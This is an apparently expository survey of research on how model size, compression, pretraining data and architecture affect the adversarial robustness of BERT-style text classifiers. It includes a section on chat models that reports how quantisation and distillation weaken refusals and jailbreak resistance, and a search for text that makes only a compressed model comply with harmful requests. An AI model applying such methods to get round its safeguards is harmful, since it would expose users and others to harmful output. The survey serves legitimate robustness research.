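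*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) mathematically separates the effects of training from those of capacity. It again studies a transformer with linear attention that learns from examples in its prompt, but this one has as many layers as the data require. In the simplest case, a numerical input feature has an average of μ for positive examples and −μ for negative ones, with variance s². The best classifier gives this feature a weight of μ/s² without an attack and μ/(s² + τ) under attack, where τ grows with the attacker's budget.

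A made-up example with two features shows the effect. The first feature has μ = 1 and s² = 1. The second is weak but very consistent, with μ = 0.1 and s² = 0.01. The attacker may move the input by a total distance of 0.51, which makes τ = 1.

| Classifier | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Average score of a positive example | Same score after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
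| Best without attacks | 1 | 10 | 2.0 | −3.1 |
| Best under attack | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.25 |

Both classifiers have two weights. The ordinary classifier relies on the faint feature, which a small change can reverse, so the attack turns its average score negative.

Kumano proved that adversarial pretraining can bring a deep enough linear transformer arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error under attack, while standard pretraining can't, even with unlimited data. More complex data require more layers, but by Kumano's measure the ordinary classifier is just as complex as the robust one, so robustness requires no extra depth in this setting. Real text is far messier than the features in Kumano's proof, and a robust boundary for it may well require more capacity.

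### More dimensions can help the attacker

Goodfellow and colleagues gave a reason why size might do harm. Consider a model that multiplies each of h input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every input by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by

ε × a × h

where a is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. With ε = 0.01, a = 0.5 and h = 768, the score moves by 3.8. With h = 4,096, the width of ALBERT-xxlarge, it moves by 20.5, although no single input has changed any more than before.

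Wider networks usually have smaller weights, which offsets part of this effect. Real networks also aren't linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that image classifiers were unusually non-linear in the directions that attacks take. An attacker who can only swap words can't adjust thousands of numbers separately, so a wider model doesn't automatically give that attacker more options.

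Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much control an attacker gets from each bit of input. Fort gave language models random text and altered the vectors of the first few tokens, without limiting the size of the change, to force a chosen continuation. For each model, he found κ, the number of output tokens that the attacker could dictate by controlling one input token's vector. With vectors of d numbers, 16 bits per number and a vocabulary of V tokens, he defined attack resistance as

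χ = 16d / (κ log₂ V)

This is the number of input bits needed to control one output bit. For the smallest Pythia model, with d = 512, κ = 24.2 and V = 50,304, it comes to 21.7.

| Model | Parameters | Output tokens controlled (κ) | Attack resistance (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 33M | 27 | 28.9 |
| Pythia | 70M | 24 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 160M | 36 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 410M | 70 | 15.0 |
| Pythia | 1.4B | 128 | 16.3 |
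| Pythia | 2.8B | 105 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3B | 43 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3B | 78 | 26.8 |

Within Pythia, resistance showed no steady trend, staying between 15 and 25 while the parameter count rose 40-fold. The larger models have longer vectors, so controlling one of their tokens generally gave the attacker more power over the output. TinyStories, the smallest model, had higher resistance than any Pythia model. The two Phi models have the same size and vector length, yet their resistance differed by a factor of almost two.

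Fort suggests that models are vulnerable because their inputs have far more dimensions than their outputs. A classifier with two labels is an extreme case because it outputs only one bit. When Fort replaced whole tokens in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, controlling one output bit took about 8.3 input bits. Choosing among TextFooler's 50 candidate replacements provides log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits, so by this rough arithmetic replacing two words would be enough to flip a label. Fort didn't repeat the token attack on larger models, so whether they would need more input bits per output bit is unknown.

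## Does compressing a model make it easier to attack?

Compression produces a lighter version of a trained model. Comparing the original with the compressed version tests the effect of size on robustness more directly than comparing models that different teams trained separately, because one is derived from the other. But compression methods differ in what they change, and some don't change the parameter count.

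### How each method alters a model

**Distillation** gives the student its own weights, so it can behave differently from the teacher on altered texts even if the two agree on ordinary ones. DistilBERT learned from BERT during pretraining, while other students learn from a BERT that has already been fine-tuned.

Magnitude pruning sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, while head pruning removes whole attention heads. Heads hold a modest share of the weights, so removing 65 of BERT-base's 144 heads (45%) removes only about 13 million of its 110 million parameters.

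**Quantisation** rounds the weights. A common scheme stores each number r as a whole number q, where

r ≈ S(q − Z)

S is the step size and Z is the whole number that stands for zero. Suppose a layer's weights run from −0.5 to 0.5. With 8 bits there are 256 levels, so the step is 1/255 ≈ 0.0039, and a weight of 0.1234 rounds to 31 steps, or 0.1216. With 4 bits there are 16 levels, so the step is 1/15 ≈ 0.067, and the same weight rounds to 2 steps, or 0.1333. Post-training quantisation rounds the weights once, after training. Quantisation-aware training imitates the rounding during fine-tuning, so the weights can adjust to it.

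**Module replacement** swaps out parts of the network during training. In BERT-of-Theseus, one new layer replaces each pair of BERT's layers. At every training step, the text goes through either the old pair or the new layer, chosen at random. The probability of using the new layer starts at, for example, 50% and rises to 100%, after which the old layers are no longer needed. The new layers are trained directly on the task, without a teacher's probabilities.

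### Ten versions of one BERT model

In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues applied all four methods to BERT-base and ran TextFooler on every version. The task was MNLI.

| Version | Layers | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Attack success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT-base | 12 | 84.5% | 8.1% | 90% | 89.6 |
| Truncated to six layers, then fine-tuned | 6 | 81.1% | 4.4% | 95% | 78.0 |
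| DistilBERT | 6 | 82.4% | 5.9% | 93% | 80.8 |
| Plain distillation | 6 | 81.1% | 6.2% | 92% | 80.1 |
| BERT-PKD (distillation) | 6 | 81.3% | 6.4% | 92% | 81.9 |
| TinyBERT (distillation) | 6 | 82.7% | 6.7% | 92% | 82.1 |
| BERT-of-Theseus | 6 | 81.8% | 8.3% | 90% | 89.7 |
| Head pruning (45%) | 12 | 80.9% | 9.1% | 89% | 90.5 |
| Quantisation-aware training, 8-bit | 12 | 83.4% | 6.8% | 92% | 82.7 |
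| Post-training quantisation, 8-bit | 12 | 80.7% | 40.2% | 50% | 91.6 |

The success rates are estimates from the two accuracy columns. The after-attack accuracies are averages over three runs, which varied by only 0.1 or 0.2 points.

Six of these versions have six layers and about 66 million parameters each, but their after-attack accuracy ranges from 4.4% to 8.3%, so depth and parameter count alone don't determine robustness. BERT-of-Theseus did as well as the original, which has twice as many layers. The differences are small in practice, since TextFooler still flipped about nine in ten correct answers, but they are much larger than the variation between runs.

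The truncated model and the plain distilled model are the most similar pair. Both started from the same six layers of BERT and reached the same clean accuracy, but the distilled model was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities. Its after-attack accuracy was 6.2%, compared with 4.4% for the truncated model, so distillation recovered part of the robustness lost by removing the upper layers. Whether distillation took place during pretraining or fine-tuning made no significant difference.

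Rai and colleagues give a better case for size. Their BERT-Attack test on IMDB reviews also covered three smaller BERT models. Apart from BERT-base, which also supplied the replacement words, the models rank exactly in order of size:

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 340M | 94.4% | 56.4% | 40% |
| BERT-base (also the attacker) | 110M | 91.3% | 22.0% | 76% |
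| DistilBERT | 66M | 92.2% | 34.4% | 63% |
| BERT-medium | 42M | 90.7% | 31.4% | 65% |
| BERT-mini | 11M | 88.9% | 24.6% | 72% |
| BERT-tiny | 4.4M | 85.1% | 11.0% | 87% |

The four smallest models are all distilled, so the trend may reflect size, distillation or both. It also comes from one attack on film reviews, the task where larger models most consistently do better.

### Why did rounding seem to help so much?

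Post-training quantisation raised BERT's after-attack accuracy from 8.1% to 40.2% without removing any weights. On SST-2, the gain was smaller, from 7.5% to 26.5%.

Low precision alone can't explain the gain in after-attack accuracy, which appeared only when rounding was the last step. The version with quantisation-aware training also uses 8 bits, but its after-attack accuracy was only 6.8%. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the rounded model further, its after-attack accuracy dropped from 40.2% to 7.1%, and distilling it gave 7.5%. But when they pruned and distilled a model before rounding it, it scored 38.4%.

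Neshaei, Boreshban and colleagues (2024) found similar gains in *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers*. They rounded fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT models to 8 bits and tested them on 1,000 texts per task. Besides TextFooler, they used PWWS, another greedy synonym attack, and PSO, which uses an evolutionary search. The figures are accuracies after the attack. The Emotion task is to name the feeling in a tweet.

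| Model | SST-2: TextFooler | SST-2: PWWS | SST-2: PSO | Emotion: TextFooler | Emotion: PWWS | Emotion: PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6.0% | 12.0% | 7.0% | 2.0% | 6.9% | 7.8% |
| BERT, 8-bit | 27.0% | 55.7% | 16.0% | 19.9% | 29.3% | 13.5% |
| DistilBERT | 3.7% | 14.2% | 7.0% | 1.5% | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| DistilBERT, 8-bit | 27.0% | 45.5% | 16.5% | 15.7% | 27.3% | 9.7% |

The gains averaged 18.7 points, while clean accuracy hardly changed. On Rotten Tomatoes, quantisation seemed to beat adversarial training, with after-attack accuracy of 41.7% compared with 18.7%.

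However, this was probably a transfer attack. Neshaei and colleagues say they generated the adversarial examples and then gave the same ones to the original and the quantised models. If the examples came from attacks on the originals, the comparison favours the quantised models. TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, so many of its examples only just cross the decision boundary. In the invented review from earlier, "quaint" and "farce" lowered the probability of "positive" to 0.41. If rounding raised that by 0.1, the quantised model would classify the review correctly, although a new attack on that model might still fool it easily.

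Transfer can't explain the earlier result, because Xu and colleagues attacked each version directly. They suggest that rounding acts as regularisation by removing fine detail that the model had overfitted to its training data. More fine-tuning would then restore the overfitting, which is consistent with the sharp drop to 7.1%. Neshaei and colleagues similarly suggest that less precise weights make a model less sensitive to small changes. But regularisation usually helps a model on unseen texts, and in Xu and colleagues' tests rounding lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 points. Further fine-tuning recovered 2.2 of those points, but the robustness disappeared.

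The other possibility is that rounding distorts the scores that guide the attacker's search, much as extreme confidence does, and it could also make them noisy. In the method that Neshaei and colleagues used, the rounding step size for the numbers passing through the network depends on the input. Two nearly identical sentences can therefore be rounded slightly differently, and TextFooler works by comparing such sentences.

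Xu and colleagues measured how closely each version's probabilities matched the original's, with 100 meaning identical. The post-training quantised model had the lowest score of the ten, 80.8. But BERT-of-Theseus scored almost as low, at 82.5, and was no more robust than the original, so a change in the probabilities isn't enough by itself to make a model harder to attack.

A comparison between the two papers is more suggestive. A direct attack should normally lower a model's accuracy much more than examples borrowed from an attack on another model. Yet on SST-2, quantised BERT's accuracy was 26.5% under the direct TextFooler attack and 27.0% on the apparently borrowed examples. This pattern would appear if quantisation hampered the attack's search, though the models came from different laboratories and the match may be a coincidence.

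Neither paper tests either explanation. One test would be to recalibrate the quantised model and attack it again, as Raina and colleagues did with their overconfident classifier. Another would be to take the texts where the direct attack on the quantised model failed, use the unquantised model to make adversarial examples from them, and try those examples on the quantised model. If many worked, the direct attack had missed weaknesses in the quantised model.

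### Tests that defeat shortcuts

A compressed model can also become less reliable in ways that attack searches don't measure. In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned compressed models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, a fixed set of 30,000 sentence pairs. Many MNLI pairs with the same words in both sentences have the same meaning, so a model can learn to count shared words instead of using the sentences' meaning. HANS contains pairs on which that shortcut fails. For example, "The judge thanked the actor" does not follow from "The judge was thanked by the actor".

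| Model | Parameters | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109M | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| Magnitude pruning, 20% | 87M | 84.4% | 55.5% |
| Magnitude pruning, 40% | 65M | 84.0% | 54.7% |
| Magnitude pruning, 60% | 44M | 83.4% | 52.8% |
| Magnitude pruning, 70% | 33M | 81.8% | 52.2% |
| Six layers, pretrained from scratch | 66M | 81.6% | 52.2% |
| Six layers, truncated from BERT | 66M | 80.8% | 51.6% |
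| MiniLM (distillation) | 66M | 83.1% | 51.4% |
| DistilBERT | 66M | 82.3% | 51.2% |

Guessing would score 50% on HANS, so even BERT-base is less than ten points above chance, and DistilBERT is barely above it. Pruning 20% of BERT's weights did not lower its MNLI score but removed almost half of its margin over chance on HANS. Parameter count again explains only part of the results. The pruned model with 65 million parameters scored 3.5 points higher than DistilBERT, and one with half as many parameters still scored a point higher.

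Du and colleagues calculated a relative bias to combine results from several tasks. BERT-base's accuracy was 29.0% lower on HANS than on MNLI, in relative terms, and the 65-million-parameter pruned model's was 34.9% lower. The pruned model's relative bias is the second figure divided by the first, or 1.20. A value above 1 means a model relies on shortcuts more than BERT-base does.

The six-layer model pretrained from scratch had an average bias score of 1.130 across fact-checking, duplicate-question detection and MNLI, compared with 1.159 for DistilBERT and 1.162 for MiniLM. Du and colleagues conclude that compression itself contributes to the problem. The evidence is thin, because the gap is small and, on duplicate questions, DistilBERT was less biased than the model pretrained from scratch (1.006 against 1.045).

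Du and colleagues have better evidence that training matters at a fixed size. Pruned models did worst on the hard MNLI examples, which shortcuts don't solve, so the team estimated how difficult each training example was and made the teacher's probabilities less confident on the easy ones. At the strongest setting for MNLI, a teacher's probability of 98% becomes about 83%. This raised MiniLM's HANS accuracy from 51.4% to 57.8%, most of the way to BERT-base's, without adding parameters. Pruning methods designed for robustness have done less well against attacks. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites benchmarks in which they were only marginally better than ordinary pruning.

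Results on HANS and TextFooler can also differ for the same kind of compression. Removing 45% of BERT's attention heads slightly raised its accuracy under TextFooler. When Du and colleagues removed only about 20%, accuracy on HANS fell by four to six points, though accuracy on MNLI stayed the same.

### Compressed models for code

Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *Model Compression vs. Adversarial Robustness*, ran similar comparisons on three models that read and write code. They compressed the models and attacked them by renaming variables, which doesn't affect what a program does. The tasks included spotting duplicated code and security flaws. The compressed models kept most of their accuracy on unaltered code, but in general they were harder to attack than the originals in fewer than 23% of comparisons. Distilled models were never harder to attack than the originals.

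The distilled models were probably also the most compressed, so these results don't show that distillation is the riskiest method. Earlier researchers had used the same distillation technique to shrink CodeBERT from 476 megabytes to 3. Pruning removed at most 45% of CodeBERT's weights, and rounding from 32 bits to 8 cuts storage to about a quarter. The distillation technique also worked only for CodeBERT on two tasks, so with four attacks there were just eight comparisons.

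Quantisation after fine-tuning usually made these models easier to attack, the opposite of what happened with BERT. Unlike in the BERT experiments, Awal and colleagues calibrated the rounding on sample data beforehand and kept it fixed, which should make the scores less noisy. That would fit the idea that noisy scores hinder an attack's search, but the tasks and attacks also differed.

In *Smaller = Weaker?*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about quantisation. They tested code-writing models with 350 million to 33 billion parameters. The quantised version lost less accuracy on altered instructions in 51.59% of their experiments, and the original lost less in 42.86%. Those percentages match 65 and 54 wins out of 126. If that was the number of experiments, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time.

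The scoring also favours the weaker model, because it compares losses in percentage points. If the original falls from 50% to 40% and the quantised model from 40% to 32%, both have lost a fifth of their accuracy, but the quantised one counts as more robust. Fang and colleagues did not search for a successful attack. They capitalised random letters, swapped in random synonyms, or translated the instructions into German and back.

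### Chat models and their refusals

The main worry with chat models is that compression weakens their safety training. *Compressed but Compromised?* (2025) found, however, that pruning 10% to 30% of the weights, or quantising down to 4 bits, made models more resistant to jailbreaks, while heavier compression made them less resistant. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) also found a slight benefit from quantisation. AWQ, a 4-bit method that protects the weights that matter most on a sample of text, did best, cutting the attack success rate by 15.9%. The suggested explanation, that compression filters out noise that jailbreaks exploit, is only a hypothesis.

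Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found less reassuring results after testing six models in up to nine formats, including AWQ and GPTQ, another 4-bit method. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points in seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions, even though a standard measure of text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved.

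The smaller models generally lost more:

| Model | Change in refusals, AWQ | Change in refusals, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | −62 points | −68 points |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | −23 points | −21 points |
| Mistral, 7B | −16 points | −12 points |

The number of bits was a poor predictor of how much the refusal rate changed. A different 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, never changed it by more than 2.7 points, while AWQ changed it by up to 56.8. One possible reason is that AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to decide how to round. If the sample contains no harmful requests, the rounding can't be chosen to limit damage to refusals. Kadadekar found that neurons involved in refusals had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this didn't predict which models would stop refusing.

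*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found the same difference between small and large Qwen3 models. Plain 4-bit rounding raised the share of harmful requests that the 1.7-billion-parameter model fulfilled from 56.7% to 77.6%. For the 4-billion model, the share rose only from 14.7% to 19.0%. That is about 13 more requests out of 300, which could easily be chance. With AWQ, the larger model's share fell to 11.0%. The small model's 77.6% may overstate the danger, because 42% of its replies had become repetitive and incoherent.

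For distillation, the choice of training text seems to matter most. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* found that a distilled model's safety depends heavily on its training data. A student that sees few refusals has little chance to learn them from its teacher. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) report that Llama 3.1 8B refused 87% of harmful requests, while two 4-billion-parameter students distilled from it refused 36%.

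*UniComp* is the broadest comparison of pruning, quantisation and distillation in chat models, but its jailbreak results look unreliable. The automatic judge agreed with people on only 8 of 13 jailbreak answers. Several scores are also identical to two decimal places. Both uncompressed models score 86.97%, both AWQ versions score 77.85%, and three compressed versions of Qwen2.5 score 35.00%. With 1,300 prompts, so many matches are very unlikely to be chance.

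Attackers can also look for inputs that affect only the compressed version. Agnihotri and colleagues searched for a piece of text that would make the 4-bit Qwen3-4B comply with harmful requests while the original kept refusing. On requests not used in the search, the gap in compliance rates widened from 8.2 to 13.6 points. Most of that increase came from the original refusing more often, as the 4-bit model's compliance rose by only two points.

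## How much do pretraining data and architecture matter?

Compression changes a model's size and its training at the same time. Comparing models of similar size but with different training or architectures shows how much robustness can vary for reasons other than parameter count. The best-known such comparison uses AdvGLUE, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in 2021.

### How AdvGLUE was made

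AdvGLUE has 4,978 test examples made with 14 attack methods. They cover five GLUE tasks: SST-2, MNLI, QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing), QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question), and RTE (whether one text follows from another).

1. **Attack.** Wang and colleagues ran eight automatic attacks on up to 1,000 ordinary examples per dataset. Five of the attacks change words, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, and three rephrase whole sentences. The targets were a BERT model, a RoBERTa model and an ensemble of RoBERTa models.
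2. **Keep what transfers.** An example found on one target stayed only if it also fooled the other two. Examples with more than 15% of their words changed went out, as did rephrased sentences that strayed too far from the original meaning.
3. **Ask people.** Five annotators labelled each remaining example. It stayed if at least four agreed and their label matched the original.
4. **Add the rest.** The other six methods skipped these checks. Two add distractions, such as a random web address, and four are collections of examples that people wrote by hand or from templates. They supply about a third of the test set.

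The filters rejected between 86% and 96% of the successful automatic attacks, depending on the task. On SST-2, TextFooler's success rate fell from 95% to 9%.

In Wang and colleagues' breakdown, automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of examples before annotators saw them, many because they didn't transfer. Annotators then rejected roughly 50% to 70% of the rest, accepting about 30% to 50% of the examples they judged. The survival rate of about 10% mentioned earlier counts only examples that passed both steps, so it isn't the share of attacks that people would accept as valid.

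### Six models ranked by size and by score

Here are the average scores of the six undefended models. The parameter counts come from other sources, and those for ELECTRA and DeBERTa are approximate. The last column is the average without MNLI and RTE.

| Model | Parameters | GLUE | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE, three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 340M | 85.8 | 33.7 | 33.3 |
| ELECTRA-large | 335M | 93.2 | 41.7 | 56.0 |
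| RoBERTa-large | 355M | 91.4 | 50.2 | 53.5 |
| T5-large | 770M | 90.4 | 56.8 | 59.2 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 235M | 91.9 | 59.2 | 58.3 |
| DeBERTa-large | 400M | 92.7 | 60.9 | 56.6 |

ALBERT-xxlarge has the fewest parameters and comes second. BERT-large, with about 100 million more, comes last by a wide margin.

Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on how closely size and score agree. With d for the difference between a model's rank by size and its rank by AdvGLUE score, the squared differences add up to 26, so for n = 6 models

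1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 156/210 ≈ 0.26

(The correlation is 0.31 if ELECTRA-large counts as larger than BERT-large; the two models are almost the same size.) About a third of all possible orderings of six models would give a correlation at least this high, so the result is compatible with either no relation or a strong one. Without ALBERT, the correlation is 0.8.

ALBERT-xxlarge has the fewest parameters of the six models, but it does roughly eight times as much arithmetic as BERT-large. Moving it from smallest to largest in the size ranking, with the others kept in order, raises the correlation to 0.77. The table is therefore decent evidence against parameter count as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out that heavier computation helps.

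### Is the benchmark unfair to BERT and RoBERTa?

Every example that passed the filters had already fooled a BERT model and several RoBERTa models. The BERT-large and RoBERTa-large in the table are new fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, but they start from the same pretrained weights as those models. BERT-large scored below chance on all five tasks, as one would expect if the examples were selected for fooling models like it. An AdvGLUE score is therefore a poor estimate of how often a new attack would succeed.

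Wang and colleagues answer this objection by pointing to ELECTRA-large, which was not used to construct the examples but still scored lower than RoBERTa-large. The examples must therefore expose weaknesses that different models share.

The reply depends on two tasks, MNLI and RTE. ELECTRA scored 15% and 20% on the two halves of MNLI, where guessing would give about 33%, and 23% on RTE, where guessing would give about 50%. Such low scores could come from attacks that fooled it nearly every time or from mixed-up labels in the test. On the other three tasks, ELECTRA did slightly better than RoBERTa. Counting only those three, T5 comes first, RoBERTa drops to second from last, and all the models except BERT are within six points of each other.

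In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) give more direct evidence that this sort of construction is unfair. They fine-tuned 18 models and used each in turn to filter ordinary test sets. The filter removed examples that simple classifiers could label correctly from that model's internal vectors, leaving the harder ones. A tested model that shared pretrained weights with the filtering model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose.

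Phang and colleagues saw the same thing in ANLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool particular models. On the two rounds aimed at RoBERTa-large, most models scored around chance, but RoBERTa-large scored well below it. AdvGLUE includes 193 examples from ANLI.

BERT's last place is harder to explain by how the benchmark was built. AdvGLUE also includes 57 examples from AdvSQuAD, a set of trick questions published in 2017, the year before BERT came out, so they weren't written to fool it. BERT-large got 6 of them right, RoBERTa-large got 20, and the other four models got between 25 and 31.

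### The same design with a different training recipe

BERT-large and RoBERTa-large are the most informative pair in the table. As with the base versions, the two models' layers match, and RoBERTa's few extra parameters come from its vocabulary. RoBERTa-large scored 16.5 points higher, even though any unfairness in the benchmark probably hurt RoBERTa at least as much as BERT, since two of the three targets were built from RoBERTa.

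The remaining factors are the training recipe and the tokeniser. *Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis* (2025) summarises how RoBERTa's developers changed BERT's recipe: they used ten times as much text, dropped the next-sentence task, trained for more steps, and hid a new random selection of words each time a text came up. They concluded that BERT had been badly undertrained.

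When an attacker searches for each model's own weaknesses, RoBERTa's advantage is smaller. These are attack success rates calculated from Wang and Lin's results for undefended base-size models:

| Task | Attack | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTaV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | TextFooler | 95.4% | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| | TextBugger | 73.3% | 64.1% | 62.3% |
| MRPC | TextFooler | 97.3% | 93.0% | 96.6% |
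| | TextBugger | 96.1% | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| SciTail | TextFooler | 52.1% | 54.3% | 50.8% |
| | TextBugger | 65.3% | 66.1% | 64.6% |

Across eight comparisons, including the SST-2 results given earlier, RoBERTa was harder to fool than BERT in six, by one to nine points. In Raina and colleagues' results on Rotten Tomatoes, BERT was harder to fool.

In Turbal and colleagues' study, changing the training recipe from BERT's to RoBERTa's affected robustness more than tripling the parameter count did. Which model was more robust depended on the task, but not on the size. On political bias, attacks succeeded against 47% of BERT-base's correct answers and 35% of RoBERTa-base's. For the large versions, the rates were 50% and 36%. RoBERTa also did better on hate speech, while BERT did slightly better on gender bias at both sizes.

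*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) reports the largest gap. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked classifiers that detect toxic comments, using a white-box attack that nudges the input vectors in a harmful direction and then moves them to the nearest real words. On Jigsaw, a set of Wikipedia comments, the attack succeeded on 67.9% of texts against BERT-base and 32.6% against RoBERTa-base. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements, the rates were 69.1% and 60.8%.

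The attack used BERT-base to propose replacement words, which may have given it an advantage against BERT. The Jigsaw figures are also weak evidence of how easily toxic comments get past a filter, because only 583 of the 7,400 comments were toxic. At least 4,443 of the 5,026 successes against BERT therefore made a harmless comment look toxic.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the Jigsaw gap to architecture, but BERT and RoBERTa both have 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Their analysis of those heads suggests that the cause is pretraining. They switched off one head at a time and checked how many of the adversarial examples the model then classified correctly. Each model's most harmful head was the same on both datasets, in layer 9 for BERT and layer 6 for RoBERTa. The pretrained weights can explain this difference in location, while the shared design can't.

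### More text, or more varied text?

RoBERTa's recipe changed several things at once, so we can't credit its advantage to the extra text alone. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, give some support for the idea that the extra text helped, though they studied natural changes in text, not attacks. They trained models on one kind of text, such as short reviews by critics, and tested them on another, such as long reviews by ordinary viewers. The table shows how many points each model's score changed.

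| Trained on → tested on | DistilBERT | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics' film reviews → viewers' reviews | – | −4.4 | −5.3 | −2.8 |
| CNN articles → Daily Mail articles | −10.2 | −6.6 | −7.4 | +0.7 |
| Headlines → news paraphrases | – | −17.1 | −24.7 | −15.8 |
| Telephone speech → face-to-face speech | −1.4 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

Increasing model size did not close the gap for BERT or ALBERT. BERT-large was more accurate than BERT-base on most of the tests, but it usually lost as much accuracy or more when the text changed. RoBERTa-large, about the same size as BERT-large, lost less in every row. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's larger and more diverse pretraining text is the reason.

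The amount of pretraining text can't fully explain differences in robustness. GloVe, an older set of word vectors, was trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion, but models built on GloVe were generally much less robust.

Hendrycks and colleagues also conclude that distillation can reduce robustness. DistilBERT lost more performance than BERT-base on the news articles and on speech. But on restaurant reviews, with models trained on one cuisine and tested on another, DistilBERT held up better in nine of twelve tests.

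None of this shows that a model that handles new kinds of text will also resist an attacker. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), real edits to reading passages lowered encoder models' scores by at most 3.06%, far less than a deliberate search for damaging edits usually does.

### What ELECTRA, DeBERTa and ALBERT change

The other encoders in AdvGLUE differ from BERT in their design, their pretraining task, or both.

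**ELECTRA** has a different pretraining task. A small helper network replaces some words in a text with plausible alternatives, and the main model judges whether each word is the original. ELECTRA-large came second from last on AdvGLUE, even though this task seems like ideal practice for resisting word substitution. But DeBERTaV3 learned from the same kind of task and was harder to fool than BERT in all eight comparisons in Wang and Lin's tests, so the pretraining task alone evidently doesn't determine robustness.

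DeBERTa changes BERT's attention step by keeping separate vectors for a word's content and its position. BERT instead adds the two together at the start. DeBERTa's attention compares content with content, content with position, and position with content. The version tested in AdvGLUE still learned by guessing hidden words. DeBERTaV3 combines this attention with ELECTRA's pretraining task, so its good results could come from either.

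**ALBERT** has a repeated layer, unlike BERT, and it replaces BERT's next-sentence task with one in which the model judges whether two consecutive passages are in the right order. ALBERT-xxlarge's second place could come from the repeated layer, its large width, the extra pretraining text or the new task.

Separating the effects of data and architecture requires models that differ in only one of them. In *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025) came close by comparing the RoBERTa, ModernBERT and DeBERTaV3 designs, all trained on the same French text. ModernBERT is a 2024 encoder designed mainly for speed and long documents. On the French version of an MNLI-style task, RoBERTa scored 81.8%, ModernBERT 83.3% and DeBERTaV3 84.8%. DeBERTaV3 also led on all the other tasks, although it was trained on one pass through the text and ModernBERT on about three. A second ModernBERT,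 trained on a cleaner collection with about three times as much distinct text, was hardly any better.

These scores are on unmodified text, so they show that design can matter when the training data is fixed, but not that it matters for robustness. Antoun and colleagues released their ModernBERT models, and the other two were already public, so a natural next experiment would be to attack all three. Each model would need several fine-tuning runs, because some of the ModernBERT runs failed to converge.

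Recent attacks on ModernBERT show that its newer design does not protect it against paraphrasing. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) tested an adversarially trained ModernBERT detector of machine-written text. The detector handled simple character changes well, but after sentence-level paraphrasing it caught only about 51% of machine-written texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) tested a ModernBERT classifier that separates truthful statements from lies. The classifier recognised only 9% of the lies after language models had reworded them. These results do not show whether ModernBERT is more or less robust than older encoders.

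Changing a model's architecture can make it more robust without new pretraining. *IM-BERT* (2025) treats BERT's layers as steps in solving a differential equation and uses a more stable method for each step. The modified model started from BERT-base's weights, and its largest gain over BERT-base on any of AdvGLUE's validation sets was 9.8 points. These sets are small because about nine tenths of AdvGLUE is in the hidden test set.

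### Eight encoders given the same extra training

The best evidence that training can outweigh both design and size comes from random damage to text. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, tested eight encoders: BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, ALBERT, ELECTRA, DeBERTa, XLNet and the encoder half of T5. They deleted words at random and measured how well each model could still judge whether two sentences had similar meanings. If ε is the share of words deleted, the share of the original score that remains is roughly

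e^(−kε)

so a model with a higher k degrades faster. At first k ranged from 2.1 to 9.7. Then all eight models had the same short extra training, on 50,000 pairs of related sentences. It taught them to give related sentences similar vectors and unrelated ones different vectors. Afterwards every k was between 1.41 and 1.57. At k = 1.5, deleting a fifth of the words leaves e^(−0.3) ≈ 74% of the score.

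ALBERT and DistilBERT had nearly the same curve as the larger models after the same final stage of training, so neither size nor design had much effect at that point. Some of the models' initial differences may have arisen because they had not yet been trained to compare sentences. An attacker who chooses which words to change could still find differences that random deletion does not reveal.

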